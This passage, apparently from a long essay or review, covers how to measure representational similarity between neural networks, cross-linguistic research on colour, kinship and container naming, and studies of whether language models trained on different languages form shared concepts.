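Reporting only the best-matching layers also inflates scores. Researchers seldom know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. A network with 12 layers and one with 32 give 384 pairs. If the chance scores of these pairs were independent and normally distributed, the highest would typically be about three standard deviations above the average. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but it still grows with depth. When Gröger and colleagues compared artificial networks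 filled with unrelated random numbers, the highest CKA was larger for networks of 128 layers than for networks of two. Large models are usually both wider and deeper than small ones, so an uncorrected comparison could show similarity growing with model size even when it does not.

### Calibration against random pairings

Gröger and colleagues correct for chance in a way that works for any measure. The idea is to break the link between the two networks while keeping everything else about them, by pairing inputs at random. Each network still has its own width and its own arrangement of vectors, but the vector for a picture of a cat may now be paired with the other network's vector for a truck. The procedure is:

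1. Calculate the score s for the correct pairing.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y and calculate the score again. Repeat this K times; Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
3. Put the correct score and the K shuffled scores in order, and choose a threshold τ that about 95 per cent of them do not exceed. With K = 200, τ is the 191st smallest of the 201 scores.
4. If s is no higher than τ, report 0. Otherwise, report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), for a measure whose maximum is 1.

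For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.15/0.55 ≈ 0.27, while a perfect score stays at 1. If the networks are unrelated, the correct pairing is equivalent to a random one, so the adjusted score is above zero at most 5 per cent of the time. This guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If the test set contains several photographs of each object, researchers have to shuffle in a way that preserves the groups.

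When the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, the calibration has to repeat the whole search. For each shuffle, the procedure applies the same random order to every layer of the second network, recalculates the score for every pair of layers, and records the highest. The threshold is then calculated from the K recorded scores, one from each shuffle, and the original score. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best would inflate the result again.

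A calibrated score above zero is weak evidence by itself, because the procedure tests only whether the networks are completely unrelated. Two image networks that agree only on which pictures are bright would score above zero. All 204 pairs of vision and language models that Gröger and colleagues compared were more similar than expected by chance, so the size of the score and its trend matter more. After calibration, CKA scores on that data largely stopped rising with model size, while neighbour-overlap scores still rose.

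Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating the highest score can distort a trend. The threshold tends to follow the largest chance level among all pairs of layers, and the pair with that chance level may not be the pair with the highest score. Suppose a small model's highest CKA is 0.50 and its threshold is 0.20, while a large model's are 0.55 and 0.35. The calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.31, so the large model now appears less similar. But if the pair of layers that scored 0.55 had a chance level of only 0.05, then 0.31 greatly understates their similarity. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers.

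Shi and colleagues found such a reversal in one family of language models, where the correlation between size and CKA with vision models went from 0.68 to −0.85. The family had only three sizes, and they had not predicted that the trend would also reverse when they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best. The trend kept its direction at layers fixed in advance. The objection is strong enough that the disappearance of a trend in the highest CKA shouldn't count as evidence that similarity has stopped growing. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the layers beforehand or by using the corrected CKA.

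### From all distances down to neighbours

The measures disagree partly because some are stricter than others. Shi and colleagues order them by what must match between two networks. In the following table, an exact match on one row guarantees a match on every row below it, assuming no two distances in a network are equal.

| What the networks agree on | Measure that depends on it |
|---|---|
| All distances | Procrustes |
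| All distances, apart from overall scale | Linear CKA |
| All squared distances, apart from scale and an added constant | RSA on squared distances, with an ordinary correlation |
| The order of all distances | RSA with a rank correlation |
| For each input, the order of the others by distance | None of those above |
| For each input, its k nearest neighbours | Neighbour overlap |
| Which inputs a chain of neighbours connects | None of those above |

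In the example with six pictures, the distances in the first and third networks have the same order but different values. The first and second networks match only on the bottom two rows of the table. CCA doesn't belong in the table because an invertible linear map can change even the nearest neighbours.

Some criteria are neither stronger nor weaker than each other. One recent measure joins all the inputs into the tree with the shortest total length and counts the links that two networks' trees share. Neither this tree nor the neighbour sets determine the other, but in practice they overlap heavily, since the tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the shared links, so agreement on trees was mostly the same evidence as agreement on nearest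 neighbours.

The guarantees hold only for exact agreement, which trained networks never reach. Two networks can agree closely on all distances and still give an input a different tenth neighbour if the tenth and eleventh are almost equally far away. Conversely, two unrelated networks can have a CKA near 1 if they are wide enough, even though their neighbour overlap is no higher than chance. Shi and colleagues therefore count the permitted error as part of a criterion, along with the number of neighbours, the number of inputs, the choice of layers and any calibration.

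Two studies of the same models can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that networks converge on a shared representation even when one learns from text and another from images. Taken literally, this is a claim about the top of the table, but its main evidence comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom. A study that uses CKA could contradict the hypothesis without contradicting that evidence.

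The number of inputs matters as much as the measure. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent of 1,024 inputs, but the nearest 0.001 per cent of a million. Koepke and colleagues give the example of a picture of a car. In a small collection, the nearest picture and the nearest caption may both belong to the only other car. In a large one, a vision model's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they no longer agree. A lower score in a larger collection therefore need not contradict a high score in a smaller one, because the score in the larger collection depends on finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues found that scores were roughly comparable across collections if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

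How the vectors are prepared can determine the result. Studies in this area often limit extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. Shi and colleagues found that when they did both steps in one family of language models, the models' similarity to vision models, measured by CKA, rose with language model size. When they only scaled the vectors, it fell with size.

The ordering explains how such results can be compatible, but it doesn't determine which criterion matters for concepts. If two models only need to sort pictures into the same broad categories, agreement on neighbours in a small collection is enough. But we would expect the same agreement if the models had learned different concepts from a common set, since both might separate cars from birds while one distinguished poses and the other distinguished makes of car. Evidence that the models share a single set of concepts would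 have to include agreement at fine scales as well. Requiring agreement on all distances seems too strict, though, because stretching an axis changes the distances without changing the information.

### Use, and inputs outside the test set

All these scores except stitching come from X and Y alone, so they don't measure what the rest of the network does with the representation. Two networks might both have a direction that tracks temperature, although only one uses it to produce its output. To test whether a network uses that direction, researchers would have to change the vectors along it and see whether the output changed. Stitching shows that network B can use the information in A's representation, but not that A uses it. A low score also doesn't show that two networks behave differently. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues,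 in which networks were functionally compatible although their internal representations were misaligned.

A score also applies only to the inputs in the test set. In the example of colour and shape, suppose Alice's merged concept is a single neuron that gives 1 for a red ball, −1 for a blue cube and 0 for anything else, while Bob has one neuron for colour and one for shape. On red balls and blue cubes, their CKA is exactly 1. If we add equal numbers of red cubes and blue balls, it falls to 0.71. Calibration would not have revealed this difference, because it shuffles the same red balls and blue cubes, and testing more of them wouldn't have revealed it either.

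A useful test set therefore has to include cases that one system might group together and the other might separate. For the English and Chinese models, these might be sentences about rice growing in a field, rice in a sack and rice in a bowl. A thousand sentences chosen at random would contain very few of these, so the models could get a high similarity score even if they divided rice differently.

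## Do speakers of different languages divide the world in the same way?

The English and Mandarin words for rice show that two languages can divide something differently even if their speakers don't. Linguistic relativity is the view that a language shapes how its speakers think. Its best-known defender, the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, held that people get many of their categories from their language rather than finding them ready-made in the world. His view combines two independent claims: that languages have different categories, and that their speakers think differently as a result. Researchers have tested both claims most thoroughly on colour, because the spectrum is continuous and has no obvious boundaries between colours.

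### Colour names

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay claimed that every language draws its basic colour terms from the same 11 categories, which English calls black, white, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. They also claimed that languages acquire these terms in a partly fixed order. A language with two terms separates dark from light, and later terms pick out red, then green and yellow, then blue. This is an unusually definite version of Maxwell's useful abstraction hypothesis, because it sets the number of shared categories at exactly 11.

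Berlin and Kay's evidence was weak. Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, point out that 17 of the 20 languages were written languages of industrial societies. Berlin and Kay tested only one speaker of most of the languages, in the San Francisco area, and all the speakers knew English. To meet these criticisms, the World Color Survey sent fieldworkers to speakers of 110 unwritten languages. The fieldworkers showed 330 coloured chips to an average of 24 speakers per language and asked them to name the colour of each chip.

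Kay and Regier tested whether the survey's colour terms agreed across languages more than chance would explain. They placed each term at the average position of its chips in a colour space where distance roughly matches perceived difference. They then created 1,000 artificial surveys by rotating each language's whole set of terms around the colour wheel by a random amount, which preserves the structure within each language but destroys any agreement between languages. The real terms clustered more tightly than those in any artificial survey. They were also closer to the terms in Berlin and Kay's original sample than expected by chance, so the spread of industrial society cannot explain the agreement.

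These are tendencies rather than a fixed list. Most of the surveyed languages have a single word covering green and blue, and its typical centre lies between those of English "green" and "blue". Kay and Cook report in *World Color Survey* that a few languages violate the general pattern, but that the ones critics had proposed as counterexamples turned out to fit it.

The Hadza of Tanzania are a harder case. According to *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, the average speaker could name only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and the group as a whole gave each tile about eight different names. Yet when a speaker gave several tiles the same name, those tiles all fell within one universal category 74 per cent of the time. The speakers had all the universal categories between them, though no single speaker did. If this is right, even people who share a language can use different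 subsets of the universal categories.

### Simplicity against accuracy

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, explain how languages can differ this much and still resemble each other. A speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener uses the word to work out the colour. Having many words makes the listener's job easier but the vocabulary more complicated. Let M be what the speaker has in mind, which is slightly blurred because nobody perceives colours with perfect precision. Let W be the word and U the colour itself. A naming system q gives the probability of each word for each meaning, and the best system minimises

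F_β[q] = I_q(M; W) − β I_q(W; U).

The first term is the system's complexity, the number of bits the word preserves about the speaker's meaning. The second contains its accuracy, the number of bits the word gives the listener about the colour. The number β sets the weight of accuracy relative to simplicity.

Suppose, for example, that light red, dark red, light blue and dark blue are the only colours, and all are equally common. People never confuse red with blue, but they confuse the light and dark shades of each a quarter of the time.

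| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| "Red" and "blue" | 1 | 1 |
| "Light" and "dark" | 1 | 0.19 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.19 |

"Light" and "dark" are as complex as "red" and "blue" but much less accurate, so they are never the best choice. If every colour must have one fixed name, a single word is best when β is below 1, "red" and "blue" are best when β is between 1 and about 5.3, and four words are best above that. Of the 15 ways to group four colours, only these three are best over any range of β.

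If speakers are allowed to name a colour inconsistently, separate words for the light and dark shades become worthwhile once β passes 4. Speakers would use the words almost at random at first, and more consistently as β rises. Zaslavsky and colleagues found the same pattern in their calculations for the 330 chips. New categories appear at particular values of β, and near those values speakers should disagree about the names. This matches the survey, where some languages have no dominant name for some regions of colour.

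All the languages they analysed, including English, came close to the theoretical limit, with β only slightly above 1. To check whether almost any sensible system would do the same, they compared each language with 39 versions of itself rotated around the colour wheel. For 93 per cent of the languages, the real system had a better trade-off than all 39 rotated versions.

The model wrongly predicts that yellow will be among the first categories to appear, but languages with few terms generally have black, white and red instead. It also assumes that speakers of all languages need to mention a given colour equally often, and estimates how often from the naming data. Zaslavsky and colleagues guarded against circularity by testing the model on languages they had left out of the estimate.

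*The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* reports that colour naming in Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, changed over four decades but stayed close to the theoretical limit of efficiency. Random drift would have been unlikely to produce this result.

Good systems are therefore a small fraction of the possible ones, but there are still many of them. There are about 10^254 ways to divide 330 chips among six words, and nearly all of them are very poor because they scatter each word's chips across the colour space. But β can take any value, so the best systems form a continuous family. As β varies, the number of categories changes at definite points, which fits Wentworth's claim about discrete concepts, but the boundaries move gradually between those points, which the claim would not lead us to expect.

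Kemp and Regier had applied a similar idea to family terms in 2012, using data from 487 languages. They measured a system's complexity by the length of the shortest set of rules that defines its terms, and its informativeness by how little uncertainty a listener is left with about which relative the speaker means. English "brother" leaves one bit of uncertainty if older and younger brothers are equally likely to come up. Mandarin removes that uncertainty by using *gēge* for an older brother and *dìdi* for a younger one, but the extra distinction makes the system more complex. Kemp and Regier found that real systems lie near the best available trade-off between simplicity and informativeness. English and Mandarin can both be reasonable ways to divide brothers, while a system that used one word for fathers and younger sisters would be worse than either.

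### Do efficient names need human eyes?

The trade-off between accuracy and complexity is a general principle, so it might apply to minds quite unlike ours. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained pairs of networks to play a game that required them to communicate colours to each other. The networks developed naming systems that balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that efficient colour categories come from communicating with separate words and don't depend on human biology.

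But human biology can influence such experiments through the way colours are represented. In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, for example, the artificial speakers and listeners received each colour as a position in a space modelled on human vision. That space reflects human judgements of which colours look alike, so the networks start with much of the information needed to form human colour categories. The same formula would produce different categories for a bee, which sees ultraviolet but not red.

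Efficiency alone may not be enough to produce human-like colour names. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) found that networks developed efficient, human-like colour naming systems when they both communicated and passed their language on to new learners. Either process alone gave less clear results. The shared categories may therefore come partly from how languages spread, as well as from the structure of colour.

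### Comparing whole vocabularies

Colour and kinship are small domains that researchers chose because they are easy to study. Larger comparisons have used dictionaries and text, and their results conflict.

In *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics*, Youn, Sutton and colleagues (2015) studied words with several meanings. The Lakhota word *wí*, for example, can mean either the sun or the moon, which suggests that its speakers see a connection between them. The researchers took 22 meanings, such as "sun", "water" and "mountain", and counted the other meanings that shared a word with each one in 81 languages. The meanings formed three main clusters: one around water, one around stone and mountains, and a looser one containing earth, sky, fire and time. The researchers then grouped the languages by region, climate or whether they had a written literature. The groups' patterns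 were more alike than chance would predict, and differed no more than the patterns of random samples of languages did. They concluded that the structure is mainly due to universal features of human thought and language.

The agreement is weaker than this suggests. Youn and colleagues turned each group's pattern into a tree and checked which two of every three meanings were closest. The trees for the Americas and Oceania disagreed on 56 per cent of these triplets, while random arrangements would disagree on about 67 per cent. This is good evidence of some common structure. But with only 22 meanings and such noisy trees, failing to find an effect of culture is weak evidence that there is none.

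In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, using vectors that an algorithm had learned from the contexts in which each word appears on Wikipedia. For each word, they took its 100 nearest neighbours in one language and checked whether the translations were similarly close in the other. For example, English "beautiful" has similarities of 0.51 to 0.55 with "colourful", "love" and "delicate", while the corresponding French similarities are only 0.20 to 0.32. A word's score is the correlation between the two lists of similarities, averaged with the correlation found by starting from the other language.

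Words for numbers, units of time and close relatives aligned best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84 for the top words. Words for common actions, artefacts and natural kinds aligned much less well: "dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28, "move" 0.14 and "branch" 0.12. Among parts of speech, verbs, prepositions and conjunctions aligned worst. If words aligned best where the physical world has the clearest divisions, we would expect the reverse. Counting in tens is a cultural invention, but "five" and "ten" must have the same relation in every language that uses it.

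The low scores are partly noise. When Thompson and colleagues compared English with itself, using two different collections of text, the average score was only 0.53. But noise alone would not explain why languages aligned better when their speakers had more similar cultures, even after the researchers controlled for geography and the languages' history. Their list of meanings came from dictionaries of languages in northern Eurasia, where many people share a calendar and a way of counting. The highest-scoring domains might look less universal in a wider sample.

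Thompson and colleagues also repeated the comparison using words with several meanings, as Youn and colleagues had, and again found no significant link to culture. So the disagreement is largely about what to measure. Two languages can each have a word with the same pair of senses but differ greatly in how often they use each sense. People's ratings of Dutch and English translations agreed better with the scores based on context.

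Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, compared distant words as well as near neighbours. They used Wikipedia in 35 languages and 38,500 English essays by native speakers of those languages. The essays were all in English, so comparing them avoided the problem of translation. For each pair of languages, they correlated the distances between words, much as RSA does for networks. They then compared the correlation for words in the same cluster, such as foods, with that for words in different clusters, such as foods and religious terms.

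Distances within clusters agreed better than distances between them, by 0.038 on Wikipedia and 0.058 in the essays. This difference, though not large, was consistent across languages. It suggests that people group foods with foods almost everywhere but connect food with religion or family in ways that depend more on their culture. Two language communities could therefore agree about which words are neighbours but disagree about how clusters of words relate to each other, as the networks in the previous section could.

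Concrete words also agreed better across languages than abstract ones, whereas Thompson and colleagues found no such difference. Lewis and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their larger sample of about 10,000 words and to including distant pairs. Concrete words still varied, and for 20 of Youn and colleagues' 22 meanings, languages spoken closer together had more similar patterns.

All the comparisons based on text are limited because they measure what people write about things rather than how people sort them. The word for "dog" may appear near words about hunting in one language and near words about apartments in another, even though speakers of both would pick out the same animals as dogs.

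### Naming and sorting containers

In 1999, Barbara Malt and colleagues published the clearest test of the difference between naming and sorting. They showed speakers of American English, Mandarin and Argentine Spanish pictures of 60 ordinary containers, including bottles, jars and tubs. English speakers mostly called 19 of them jars, 16 bottles and 15 containers. Mandarin speakers used a single word, *píng*, for 40. The Spanish categories cut across the English ones rather than just merging or subdividing them.

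The participants also sorted the pictures by how similar the objects were, and the three groups largely agreed. Mandarin speakers did not treat the 40 objects called *píng* as all alike, and English speakers did not put a bottle far from a jar just because the names differ. This is strong evidence that a speaker's concepts can't be inferred directly from their vocabulary. It doesn't show that names are arbitrary, since languages still tend to extend a name to similar objects, but how far a name extends seems to depend on the language's history.

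Sorting is also a limited test, because people with the same kind of eyes were looking at the same pictures and could do much of the task using visible shape alone. They might agree less about things they can't see, such as obligations. In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) partly fill this gap by asking 253 speakers of eight languages to rate how strongly they associated each of 207 basic concepts with 13 dimensions, including colour, taste, time, emotion and social life.

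A pattern common to all the participants accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the participants' language for only about 4 per cent. Agreement is easier because the dimensions are broad, and a person from any country is likely to associate the sun with colour more than with number. The differences between languages were still systematic, and differences in climate predicted them better than differences in culture or geography. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers eight languages, but Fu and colleagues found a similar effect in text from many more. An effect of climate would fit Wentworth's example of snow, in which people differ because they have had different experiences.

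### Does a colour word change what people see or remember?

Some experiments support the second half of Whorf's view. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has a colour boundary where English has none, and doesn't mark the English boundary between green and blue. Debi Roberson and colleagues showed people a colour and later asked them to choose between it and a similar one. According to Kay and Regier, Berinmo speakers did better when the two colours lay on opposite sides of the Berinmo boundary, but not when they lay on opposite sides of the English one. English speakers showed the reverse pattern.

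Roberson and colleagues also tried to replicate an older result that favoured universal categories. Eleanor Rosch had found that the Dani of New Guinea, who have only two basic colour terms, remember the best examples of English colours better than other shades. Among the Berinmo, this advantage disappeared once the researchers corrected for guessing.

Speakers of different languages may judge colors differently because they use color names when they compare shades. In 1984 Kay and Willett Kempton showed three shades at a time to speakers of English and of Tarahumara, a Mexican language with one word for green and blue, and asked which shade was the most different. English speakers exaggerated the difference between shades on opposite sides of the boundary between green and blue, but Tarahumara speakers did not. When Kay and Kempton changed the task so that the names no longer helped, the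 English speakers' bias disappeared. In 2007 Jonathan Winawer and colleagues found something similar in Russian, which has separate basic words for light and dark blue. Russian speakers were faster to tell two blues apart when the blues had different names, but this advantage disappeared when they silently repeated a string of digits.

Not every result of this kind has held up. Aubrey Gilbert and colleagues reported in 2006 that colour names affected discrimination mainly in the right half of the visual field, which sends its signals to the half of the brain that usually handles language. Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner tried to replicate the result in 2011 and found no difference between the two halves of the visual field. The Berinmo, Tarahumara and Russian results do not depend on that difference.

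Together, these findings support a modest version of linguistic relativity. People seem to use a name as an extra label alongside what they see, which helps when the names differ but stops helping when something occupies their inner speech. Language does affect memory and judgement, but the findings are far from showing that Berinmo and English speakers have different colour spaces.

### One set or a limited stock?

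Human languages are evidence against the unique abstraction hypothesis if concepts are the categories that people name. Speakers of different languages have the same eyes and nearly the same brains, but their languages have different numbers of colour terms and draw the boundaries in different places, and many of these systems are about equally efficient. The differences also don't look like mistakes that more experience would correct. For example, an English speaker could live for years among the containers called *píng* and see no reason to put bottles and jars in one category.

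The containers and the ratings support the idea that speakers of different languages share a sense of which things are alike, so a defender of uniqueness could argue that their different names are only labels. But agreement on similarity doesn't determine a single set of categories. In the example of the four invented colours, people who agree completely about how easily the shades are confused can still have two words or four. The human evidence fits a shared space of similarities with a limited range of good ways to divide it. This is close to Maxwell's version of the hypothesis, except that for colour the range is partly continuous.

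As with infants' fast word learning, agreement among people is only weak evidence about minds in general because it could come from their shared biology, so their disagreements are more informative. A language model cannot look at bottles or the colour blue to check what it has learned about them from text. If shared perception keeps human judgements alike when languages differ, models trained on different languages could diverge more than speakers of those languages do.

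## Do language models trained on different languages form the same concepts?

Researchers have done much of the comparison that the English and Chinese puzzle calls for, using two kinds of test. In the strong test, they train separate models, each on a single language, and compare what forms inside them. These models share no parameters, and nothing in their training rewards them for matching each other. In the weak test, they look inside one model trained on many languages. Such a model has limited capacity and benefits from reusing the same components across languages, which may partly explain any concepts its languages share.

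### Rotating one vocabulary onto another

The first strong tests used word vectors like those Thompson and colleagues compared, in which each word has one fixed list of numbers. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (Mikolov, Le and Sutskever, 2013) used a small amount of bilingual data to fit a linear map from one language's vectors to another's. For English and Spanish, the right translation was among the five words nearest to the mapped vector almost 90 per cent of the time.

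Later work usually restricted the map to a rotation, which leaves all distances within a language unchanged. A rotation can translate words that are missing from the dictionary used to find it. Suppose that, in two dimensions, "cat" is at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0.8, 0.6), while Spanish "gato" is at (0, 1) and "perro" at (−0.6, 0.8). If the dictionary contains only "cat" and "gato", we match them by rotating the English vectors 90 degrees counterclockwise. The same rotation takes "dog" exactly to "perro", because the angle between the two word vectors is the same in both languages. If the angles were different, no rotation could match both pairs.

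*Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) matched words across languages without a dictionary. Its method first trains a map to turn English word vectors into vectors that a second network, trained against it, can't distinguish from the other language's own. The method then pairs frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours, fits the best rotation to those pairs (the orthogonal Procrustes problem), and repeats this with the improved pairs. It worked well even for English and Chinese. This is impressive evidence of shared structure, because the method uses only the shapes of the two sets of vectors.

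*On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) found that the method often fails. The table gives the percentage of English words whose nearest neighbour was a correct translation. For the last column, the method started from words spelled the same in both languages.

| English to | No dictionary | Starting from identical spellings |
|---|---|---|
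| Spanish | 82 | 83 |
| Polish | 47 | 53 |
| Hungarian | 45 | 47 |
| Turkish | 33 | 39 |
| Greek | 0 | 43 |
| Estonian | 0 | 31 |
| Finnish | 0 | 28 |

English and Finnish vectors still have something in common, since a crude list of identically spelled words is enough to raise the score from zero to 28 per cent. A different random start also brought Estonian, Finnish and Greek up to the level of Turkish in about one run in ten. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, similarly concluded that for distant pairs such as English and Japanese, the first guess at the map was too poor for the later steps to improve. The Finnish score stayed at zero when Søgaard and colleagues used 1.7 billion words instead of 12 million, so lack of text wasn't the cause there.

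Once the method has a dictionary, the amount of training text matters more for how well two languages align. In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) supplied 1,000 or 5,000 known translations and cut the Spanish text down to the size of smaller Wikipedias, which made Spanish as hard to align with English as Quechua. They also compared Spanish with Basque, an unrelated language, while controlling for factors such as topic and word endings. The gap between the two languages' scores fell from 0.291 to 0.129, on a scale where 1 means that the right translation always comes first. More than half of the apparent difference between the languages therefore had other causes. Lack of data doesn't account for all of that reduction, because stripping the word endings also removes a real difference between Spanish and Basque.

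Even where translation works, the match is only approximate. Søgaard and colleagues took ten samples of frequent English nouns with their Spanish translations and linked the nearest neighbours within each language. The two patterns of links were identical for only one sample. *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment* (2024) also warns that the single rotation with the best overall fit may distort some groups of words to improve the fit of larger ones. A high average is therefore weak evidence that a small group, such as words for local customs, matches well.

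### Separate models for each language

A word vector combines all the senses of a word, but a modern language model gives the word a different vector in each sentence. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) compared BERT models trained separately on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. BERT learns by filling in missing words. The similarity between the models' representations of translated sentences, measured by CKA, was only slightly lower than in models trained on two languages together.

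Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, tested whether a rotation could map the vectors of English, French and Chinese BERT models onto one another, using the text of *The Little Prince*. They fitted the rotation on half of the sentences and tested it on the rest. On average, the rotated vectors' correlation with the other model's vectors was only 0.115 higher than for untrained models. This low figure may partly reflect the small sample, since 825 sentences are few for fitting a rotation in hundreds of dimensions. The English and French models were more alike than either was to the Chinese model.

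Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, ran a much more thorough test with Goldfish, a family of small models that each learned one language. The nine main models cover English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, French, Russian, German and Japanese. Each has 125 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 megabytes of text. They share a design but no vocabulary, parameters or training text. The researchers gave each pair of models the same sentences in translation and calculated linear CKA, then shuffled one language's sentences and recalculated it. They also compared five models of roughly a billion parameters, built by different research groups for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian.

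| Comparison | CKA on translations | CKA after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, whole sentences, later words weighted more | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Goldfish, whole sentences, plain average of the words | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Goldfish, single words in context | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Five larger models, whole sentences | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| The English and Chinese models among these five | 0.70 | 0.16 |

Chance therefore explains little of the similarity. The scores rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, and they were higher for languages with similar grammar. Zhou and colleagues report two inconsistent sets of scores for individual Goldfish pairs (Chinese and Arabic get 0.64 in one and 0.77 in the other), but in both sets every pair is well above its shuffled score.

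But shuffling breaks up more than shared meaning. A sentence and its translation also tend to have similar lengths and the same names and numbers, and CKA may pick up all of these. The scores for single words are better evidence about concepts, and they are only half as high. It is hard to judge whether 0.38 is low without knowing how two English models of the same design would score if trained on different texts. Thompson and colleagues' comparison of English with itself showed that even one language can fall well short of a perfect score.

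Some of the difference between an English and a Chinese model may be unrelated to language. Zhou and colleagues also compared Goldfish's English model with an English model from the Pythia family that had the same width and depth but was trained on different text and split words differently. The two models were less similar in their middle layers than at either end.

They then fitted a rotation between each pair of Goldfish models, using about 4,000 translated sentences, and tested it on about 1,000 others. In the final layer, the sentence nearest to the rotated vector was the correct translation 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent without the rotation. From English to Chinese, it was correct 98 per cent of the time in the best layer.

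A rotation can pick the right sentence even when its output differs substantially from the target vector. For English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, Zhou and colleagues measured what the rotation failed to reproduce at the eighth layer of twelve. This error was 0.79 to 0.93 times the size of the target vectors, so the rotation accounted for only 14 to 38 per cent of their squared size (1 − 0.93² ≈ 0.14 and 1 − 0.79² ≈ 0.38). Part of the error arises because rotations cannot shrink or stretch vectors. In the final layer, an unrestricted linear map cut the error by about a third, although it found the right sentence less often.

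Zhou and colleagues think the remaining error matters little, because most of it lies in directions that the target model barely uses. That may be right for the general topic of a sentence. But a distinction that matters in only a few sentences, such as the one between raw and cooked rice, would probably also show up as a small variation in a direction that most sentences barely use. So if English and Chinese concepts differ, we should expect to find the differences in the remaining error.

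### Can one model use another's concepts?

Zhou and colleagues transplanted vectors between Goldfish models to test whether one model can use what it shares with another. They gave the English model "The capital of France is" and recorded its vectors for "France". They then gave the German model the same kind of sentence about another country, such as Japan, and replaced its vectors for Japan with the rotated English vectors for France. A trial succeeded if this raised the probability the German model gave to Paris.

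Trials succeeded 85 per cent of the time from English to German, and between 66 and 85 per cent of the time across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Vectors from the receiving model itself succeeded in 76 to 98 per cent of trials, and random vectors in about half. The researchers had fitted the rotation to whole sentences and didn't adjust it for this task, so these results are good evidence that the models represent countries in compatible ways. But the standard is lenient, because Paris only has to become more likely. It doesn't have to become the model's answer. Capitals are also an easy case, since texts in every language agree about them.

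Separate models can also learn similar procedures. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-2 with a Chinese model of the same size and architecture on sentences in which two people go out and one gives something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. Both models have components that detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the remaining one, though each also has a type of component that the other lacks. Handling grammar similarly is quite different from sharing a concept such as rice, but this similarity is in how the models work, not just in how their vectors are arranged.

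Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, explain how such similarities could arise without any contact between the models. They invented languages in which each sentence is generated from a tree of hidden symbols. The two languages share the rules for the upper levels of the tree, which represent meaning, but have different rules for the lower levels, which represent vocabulary and grammar. To predict the next word as well as possible, a network has to infer the hidden symbols from the words so far and then work down the tree to the next word.

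Networks trained separately on two such languages were most similar in their middle layers, which represent the common symbols according to the theory. They were more similar when the languages shared more levels. In models trained on both languages, similarity appeared only with enough training text. So learning to predict words can be enough to make separate models alike. But the theory depends on both languages expressing the same hidden structure, an assumption that seems safe for numbers and rivers but is much less obvious for concepts like filial piety, which are the ones the puzzle is about.

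### Many languages in one model

Researchers can study single concepts more closely in multilingual models. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a model works out the opposite of "small" in several languages. According to Zada and colleagues, Lindsey's team found the concepts that languages share mainly in the middle layers, and language-specific features in the early and late ones. Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues reported in the same year that large models share representations of grammatical concepts across very different languages. Zhou and colleagues describe the sharing found in such studies as partial.

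Zhang and colleagues found partial sharing between English and Chinese. In the multilingual model BLOOM, the same components were largely responsible for supplying the missing name in both languages. How often each component was active correlated at 0.72 between the two languages, but at only 0.48 between the name task and an unrelated task in English. When Qwen2, another multilingual model, put English verbs into the past tense, it used extra components that it hardly used in Chinese, where verbs don't change form. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found many language-specific features in the middle to late layers, including some that influence which language a model writes in.

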